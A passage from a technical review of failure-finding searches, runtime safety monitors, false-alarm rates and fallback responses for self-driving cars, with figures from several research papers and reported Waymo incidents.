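| Scenes aimed at this model | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Collisions fell by about half, and ordinary driving hardly changed. DiffusionDrive improved much less with SparseDrive's scenes than with its own, which suggests that engineers need to repeat the search when they replace the driving model. The search is also incomplete, because the copied planner predicted only 54% to 57% of the real model's collisions on ordinary recorded drives, and each generated scene has one attacking vehicle and no pedestrians or cyclists.

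*CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou et al., 2025) also automated the analysis of failures. A vision-language model classifies the cause of each failure, describes it and writes a request for similar scenes. A video generator then produces those scenes for retraining. The paper reports that the method corrected 62.5% of failure cases on nuScenes and 49.8% on a larger private dataset, and cut collision rates by 39% and 27% respectively.

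The 39% reduction is for the model UniAD, where the collision rate of planned paths fell from 0.31% to 0.19%. For VAD, the rate fell only from 0.22% to 0.20%. The analysis of causes seems to matter, because adding generated videos without it left UniAD's rate at 0.31%. But these nuScenes results come from open-loop tests and count only collisions, so they are weaker evidence than a closed-loop result. Seyam and colleagues found that one set of training scenes gave DiffusionDrive its best score on an open-loop collision test but did not improve its closed-loop driving.

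*DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) combines retraining with a check during the drive. The retraining penalizes paths that leave the road, come too close to other road users or change motion abruptly. During the drive, the system slightly varies the planned path's heading, speed and position, scores the alternatives against a map and a forecast of other road users' movements, and picks the safest. On 12,146 recorded test scenes, this reduced DiffusionDrive's worst failures, scenes with a score of zero, from 653 to 340.

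Cases of leaving the road fell from 448 to 154, which accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The benchmark's collision score rose only from 98.2 to 98.3. A map makes it easy to check whether a path stays on the road, but avoiding other road users remains a problem and also requires a good forecast of their movements.

### Failures at road works

Waymo has issued recalls over closed lanes, so road works are a natural place to search for failures. Liao, Sun and colleagues tested six vision-language planners in *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* (2025), using ROADWork, a collection of recorded drives through work zones. The planners failed in 70% to 82% of the scenarios.

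That figure is based on departures from the human driver's recorded path, some of which may have been reasonable alternatives. A planned path failed if it was on average more than 50 pixels from the recorded path in the camera image and ended more than 100 pixels away. A scenario failed if more than half of its planned paths did. The planned paths hit something only about 9% of the time, though that rate would still be far too high for a car.

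To group the failures, Liao and colleagues described each scene as a graph of cones, signs and vehicles around the car. They clustered the graphs that recurred in failed cases, then reviewed the clusters by hand and identified eight patterns, such as overreacting to signs and mishandling a lane shift. For each stored failure, a language model wrote driving rules and a short program to plan a better path. In a new scene, the system retrieves the program from the most similar failure.

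The repaired paths were 55 to 86 pixels from the recorded human paths, depending on the language model, compared with about 192 for the original planners. Collisions fell from 9% to 4% with the better model. In scenes where the car had to borrow another lane, however, the repaired paths were much closer to the human ones but led to more collisions, 17% compared with an average of 12% for the original planners.

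### Whether simulated failures would happen on a real road

Tang and colleagues treat the gap between simulated and real-world testing as a major open problem. Whether a simulated crash is informative about real crashes depends on the goal of the search.

The objection is often weak for falsification, because an engineer can examine the failure and judge whether it is plausible. Apollo's 3.8-meter limit is simple arithmetic and would work the same way in a real car, so the engineer only has to check whether real maps contain lanes 3.88 meters apart.

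A search for the most likely failure depends especially on the noise model, because "likely" means likely under that model. Warner and colleagues drew the errors at each time step independently. Ten errors in a row to the same side then have a probability of one in 512, but a badly calibrated sensor could err to the same side all day. The researchers answer that their noise model is an upper limit, so a sensor that meets the specification should do at least as well, but that limit covers only the size of the errors and not how long they persist.

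The objection is most serious for the overall failure rate. If a disturbance is ten times as common on real roads as in the model, the estimated rate of the failures it causes will be ten times too low, however many simulations engineers run. A simulated failure rate is therefore useful for comparing two software releases, but it cannot by itself show that either is safe.

Real-world checks help but are still modest. Liao and colleagues tried their repair on 100 images from 15 real work zones. The resulting paths were again closer to those people had drawn, 64 pixels away compared with 128 or more for the original planners, but no car drove them. A stronger test would stage a random sample of simulated failures on a closed track and count how many recur.

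### Why search and monitoring need each other

A search can crash a simulated car thousands of times, and fixing a flaw it finds protects every car that receives the fix. But the search covers only what the testers chose to vary. SafePlanner used one other vehicle traveling in the same direction, and Seyam and colleagues used one attacking vehicle, so neither search could have produced a crash with a pedestrian, like the one in Tempe. A runtime monitor might react to something no tester thought of, but it has only seconds to do so, and it doesn't fix the flaw for the next trip.

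Search can also supply failures for training a monitor, provided they are varied. A monitor trained only on AST's collisions would learn to recognize only one rare pattern.

Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer moved part of the search into the car. At each step, their planner generates 200 error sequences, simulates them, and picks a path that stays as far as possible from the other car in the 40 most dangerous sequences. It had 11 collisions in 130,000 runs, compared with 29 for the ordinary driver model. However, both planners failed to reach their destination in time in about 86% of runs, and the sampler assumes the other car follows a known formula.

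Search can also test the maneuvers that a monitor's alarm would trigger. Of the 520 hazardous behaviors that SafePlanner found, 157 were failures to make an emergency stop or to pull over when told to. If Apollo had relied on a monitor, even a correct and timely alarm could have led to one of those failures.

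## False alarms, warning time and the response to an alarm

A failure detector makes a car safer only if the car responds to its alarms in time and the responses to true alarms prevent more harm than the responses to false alarms cause. A high AUROC does not guarantee either condition.

### How many alarms are true

A monitor that checks 20 frames a second with a false-positive rate of 5% raises one false alert per second on average, or about 3,600 an hour. Bayes' rule gives the share of its alerts that are true:

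true share = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Here p is the share of frames that are failures, r is the monitor's recall, and f is its false-positive rate.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) gives one estimate of p, based on how often a camera detector would dangerously miss a stopped car ahead. It assumes a stopped car every 500 meters and a crash after every miss, which gives 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous misses per frame. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic, since at the paper's ten frames a second it would mean 18 crashes an hour. Even at that rate of misses, a monitor with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would raise about 122 false alerts for every true one.

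The table shows the same monitor at three failure rates. The rate in the last row is calculated from Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, an assumed average speed of 20 mph, and two seconds of failure frames before each crash.

| Source of the failure rate | Share of frames that are failures | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive test routes | About 8% | 58% |
| Salvi and colleagues | 0.05% | 0.8% |
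| Waymo's injury crashes | About 7 in a billion | 1 in 8 million |

The last row understates how useful a monitor would be, because it would also warn of near misses and minor bumps. But a monitor that performs well on a simulator's difficult routes can still be nearly useless on a car that rarely fails.

The minimum acceptable share of true alarms depends on the response. Suppose a response prevents harm B when the alarm is true and causes harm C when it is false. If a share s of alarms is true, responding is worthwhile when sB is greater than (1 − s)C. In the middle row, responding to a false alarm must therefore cause less than 1/122 of the harm that responding to a true one prevents.

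### Requiring several alerts in a row

A common remedy for false alarms is to respond only after several consecutive alerts. The table shows the effect at 20 frames a second, assuming alerts in different frames are independent. The last two columns give the average time from the start of a failure to the alarm for a monitor that flags 80% of failure frames and for one that flags 30%, which is about the rate the Structured Representation Probe achieved on one driving model.

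| Alerts required | False alarms per hour | Delay, 80% flagged | Delay, 30% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,420 | 0.06 s | 0.17 s |
| 3 | 8.6 | 0.24 s | 2.6 s |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.51 s | 29 s |

The first figure is slightly below 3,600 because adjacent false alerts count as one alarm. For the better monitor, a half-second delay cuts false alarms to about one every two days of driving. For the weaker one, waiting for even three alerts in a row takes longer on average than the two-second window for catching the probe's failures.

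Real frames are not independent, though, because a strange shadow that triggers a false alert in one frame will probably trigger one in the next. If each false alert lasted a full second, a 5% rate would mean 180 false alarms an hour, and requiring alerts in five consecutive frames would remove none of them.

### Warning time and braking distance

The next table assumes hard braking at 7 meters per second squared and a stationary obstacle in the car's path. A warning of half the stopping time is enough, because the car takes longer to reach the obstacle as it slows. The last two columns give the impact speed for a warning of 1.4 seconds, about the average for failures that the probe caught on DriveTransformer, and for the same warning with the first half second spent waiting for more alerts.

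| Speed | Time to stop | Warning needed | Impact after 1.4 s warning | Impact after 0.9 s warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 1.6 s | 0.80 s | None | None |
| 45 mph | 2.9 s | 1.44 s | 7 mph | 28 mph |
| 65 mph | 4.2 s | 2.08 s | 37 mph | 49 mph |

At 25 mph, the car has time to wait half a second for confirmation, but at 45 mph that delay turns a minor impact into a serious crash. A single threshold for all speeds is therefore hard to justify. Any delay in the brakes also reduces the warning time available. Gentler braking at 3 meters per second squared would raise the warning needed at 65 mph to 4.8 seconds.

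The highway row does not currently apply to Waymo's driverless service, because the company has paused all its freeway operations in the US. Before the pause, it allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Handing control to a person takes much longer. Under UN Regulation No. 157, the driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins its own minimum-risk maneuver. A car at 65 mph travels 290 meters in that time. Kuhn's monitor predicted most takeovers seven seconds ahead, which might be enough for an attentive driver. But a person cannot be expected to use a warning of one or two seconds.

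### What the car can do

Slowing down is the mildest response and often the best first one. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 45 to 35 mph shortens it from 29 meters to 17. If the alarm was false, slowing down has delayed the car by a few seconds.

Stopping in the lane requires working brakes and enough steering to stay in the lane. Pulling over requires far more because the car has to find free space and cross to it safely, which may depend on the same perception and planning that triggered the alarm. A Cruise car dragged a woman when it pulled over after misjudging a collision.

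A *backup controller* takes over the driving with simpler rules, as in Argus. It helps only if it can drive without the faulty part. The system can instead keep the planner and correct the perceived scene it receives, for instance by restoring an object that one sensor missed.

A *remote operator* can examine the camera images and recognize things that the car did not, such as a police officer's gesture. But connecting to the car and understanding the scene take time, so remote help is mostly useful once the car has slowed or stopped. False alarms also make remote help expensive. Suppose 3,871 cars, the number in Waymo's June recall, are driving at once, and each sends one needless request an hour that takes a minute to resolve. Those requests alone would keep about 65 operators busy. If each car instead sent 8.6 an hour, the false alarm rate in the earlier table, the requests would occupy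 about 555 operators.

### When stopping is dangerous

A stationary car is safe only if it has stopped in a safe place. On a freeway, a driver approaching at 65 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 104 meters to stop. If the self-driving car has stopped just past a bend or a crest, that driver may not see it in time.

On November 17, 2026, a driverless Waymo car became stranded on trolley tracks in San Diego, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*. With the gates down and the warning lights flashing, it reversed through a gate arm to get clear, damaging the barrier. There was no report of a train hitting the car. It is unclear from the account whether a monitor had ordered the stop, but the incident shows why "stop and wait for help" and "never drive through a lowered barrier" are both poor universal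 rules.

A stopped car can also endanger people elsewhere by blocking a fire engine or an ambulance. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation that found robotaxis disrupting emergency response. A fallback planner therefore needs a list of places where the car must not stop, such as rail crossings, junctions and fire station exits, and a way to get the car out of them even when something is wrong.

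### A fast alarm and a slower decision

One way to limit the cost of false alarms is to respond mildly at first and decide on the drastic response later. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, built an early system of this kind:

1. A fast detector converts a description of the scene into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with embeddings from normal operation. It raises an alert if the scene is less familiar than 95% of the normal ones.
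2. An alert sends the scene to a large language model, which decides whether the anomaly is dangerous and which fallback to use.
3. Until the answer arrives, the planner follows a path that keeps the available fallbacks within reach. This usually means slowing down.

The detector can run 20 times a second with an accepted false-alert rate of about 5%, which gives about one false alert per second, as in the case described earlier. If those alerts were evenly spread, the vehicle would spend nearly all its time in its cautious state, waiting for answers.

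In 500 simulated drone flights, the system always reached the fallback that the language model chose. A planner that ignored the model's delay did so in 23% of flights, and one that looked for a fallback only after the alarm did so in 15%. This is strong evidence for planning the fallback in advance. However, the simulation assumed that an answer took at most 1.5 seconds. When Sinha and colleagues timed the models for their real drone, step-by-step answers took an average of 3.1 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 18.9 seconds with GPT-4. A car at 30 mph travels 42 meters in 3.1 seconds. Newer models may well be faster, but the system is still guaranteed to reach the fallback only if the answer arrives within the assumed limit.

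The driving tests, run in the CARLA simulator, covered only detection. They recreated documented confusions, such as a stop sign pictured on a billboard. The best version caught 95% of the anomalies with a 5% false-positive rate, but it received the simulator's true list of objects. A version that used camera images caught 86% at the same false-positive rate. When its stored examples of normal driving came only from routes without the planted objects, its false-positive rate rose to 57% because it treated new scenery as an anomaly. At 20 checks a second, that would be about 11 false alerts every second.

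### Stopping when the detectors disagree

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) combines two monitors with an emergency stop and a remote control center. One monitor compares the objects found by a camera model and a lidar model, but only within a zone ahead of the car. The zone's size depends on speed, steering and braking distance. Limiting the comparison to this zone keeps harmless disagreements about distant objects from stopping the car. The other monitor looks for unfamiliar objects or behavior. At the control center, a person can change the driving mode, stop the car, drive it remotely or send someone to it.

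The team tested the monitors separately on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a parking lot. In one test, the camera model classified a car poster on a box as a truck, while the lidar model found no vehicle. The disagreement triggered an emergency stop once the box entered the zone. In the other test, a person lying on the road triggered an anomaly alarm and a stop. After the team retrained the perception model with the recorded data, the same scene no longer triggered the alarm or the stop. The paper counts this as an improvement but does not describe how the car then responded to the person.

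The tests were demonstrations and did not measure a false-alarm rate. The design also includes a milder response than stopping, in which the car switches to a backup that detects objects from the shapes of lidar clusters without AI, but Aslam and colleagues had not yet validated that switch. Stopping was a natural response to an unresolved disagreement in the parking lot, but it would be much less natural on a freeway.

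### Acting on the riskiest plausible scene

A car can also respond to perception errors without any alarm. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses a network trained on simulated drives to estimate which true situations could have produced a perception output. During the drive, the system samples several of these situations and gives the controller the riskiest one from which the car can still stay safe. If perception places the car ahead at 30 meters but distances from 22 to 34 meters are plausible, the controller acts as if it were 22 meters away.

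The correction was tested on lane keeping and adaptive cruise control in 54 CARLA scenarios, which combined three roads, six weather settings and three controllers. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with real perception. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and those 33 took an average of only 2.8% longer than with perfect perception. However, the five bad-weather settings were chosen to be extreme.

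The method's safety proof requires the true situation to be among the plausible ones. This condition held for 91.2% of samples in new test data, and Miao and colleagues attribute all 12 remaining failures to violations of it. The choice of controller also seems to matter, since nine of the 12 failures involved the same steering method and another method had no failures after correction. The system tracks only the lane and one car ahead, so city traffic would be a much harder test.

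### Scoring the whole car

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for a monitored system. Let S be a score for safety and M a score for progress on the trip, both averaged over the same scenarios:

- *Safety gain* = S with the monitor − S without it
- *Residual hazard* = S with perfect perception − S with the monitor
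- *Availability cost* = M without the monitor − M with it

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard that perception errors cause without a monitor. Safety gain can be negative, for example when a drone's monitor rejects a good landing site and the alternatives are worse.

Guerin and colleagues ran 53 simulations in which a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars while smoke, sun flare or another disturbance degrades the camera image. Their monitor stopped the car when image contrast fell too low or detections appeared in an implausible way. They scored the monitor both on how well it detected perception errors and on what happened to the car.

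| Scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor dealt with three-quarters of the hazard with little downside by the first score, but by the second it prevented half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80%. The scores differ largely because one false alarm ended the run. If 6.5% of frames trigger a false alarm, the first one comes after about 15 frames on average, and each run had 220. A real car could drive on after a needless stop, so the second score exaggerates the loss of driving time. It also exaggerates the share of accidents prevented, because the simulated car stopped instantly.

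Salvi and colleagues used the same measures to compare monitors that predict perception errors from conditions such as weather, time of day and image contrast. Their own monitor is *fuzzy*, meaning that an image can belong partly to several groups of conditions. People can read its rules. The table shows the results for dangerous failures to detect a stopped car in recorded images.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
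|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.391 |
| Decision tree | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy monitor | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |

Salvi and colleagues claim in their abstract that the fuzzy monitor increases safety more than other monitors, but its safety gain here is zero. It has the lowest availability cost because it rarely raises an alarm. A monitor that never raised one would have the same safety gain and zero availability cost. Salvi and colleagues attribute the lack of gain to having already excluded the conditions in which the detector was unreliable, which left little for a monitor to improve. That is a good argument for restricting where the car drives, but it is not evidence that the monitor improves safety.

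The test used about 2,300 images, so a hazard of 0.005 corresponds to only 11 or 12 images. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total in every row, but the totals range from 0.0038 to 0.0057. The neural network caught most of the dangerous misses but raised false alarms on 77% of all images.

Scores from different papers are not directly comparable either. For example, Dario and colleagues define safety gain as the share of dangerous images that the monitor rejects, so a perfect monitor always scores 1. Under the original definition, its score would depend on how common dangerous images are. Replaying the same scenarios with and without the monitor gives a more informative comparison, which Ferreira and colleagues also favor. In the Argus experiment, this comparison showed that a monitor can improve both safety and availability, because crashes also prevent a car from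 finishing its route.

### Evidence from deployed fleets

Most public evidence on how fallback stops and remote help work in practice is anecdotal. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who spent 50 minutes behind two stationary Waymo cars at an intersection before calling the police. Any remote help the cars requested did not get them moving in that time. In the Austin school bus case, a remote operator responded, but the car still passed the bus.

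These accounts and the San Diego case come from bystanders, videos and the press, so they are independent of Waymo, but like other filmed failures they are not representative.

Official crash reports have the opposite problem, because the company writes the narrative. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from Scottsdale, Arizona, in June 2026. In Waymo's account, a speeding SUV rear-ended its car, which was waiting at a red light, and the SUV's driver went to the hospital with serious injuries. The car had made an ordinary stop, not a fallback, but the crash shows that stationary cars get hit even where other drivers should expect them.

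Waymo filed that report under a federal crash-reporting order, so a 50-minute blockage without a collision would not appear in the same data. None of these sources gives the number of fallback stops per mile, the share that ended in a traffic lane or the time remote staff took to respond. Operators could calculate all three from their own logs. Without those figures, outsiders can tell that some stops go badly, but not how often.
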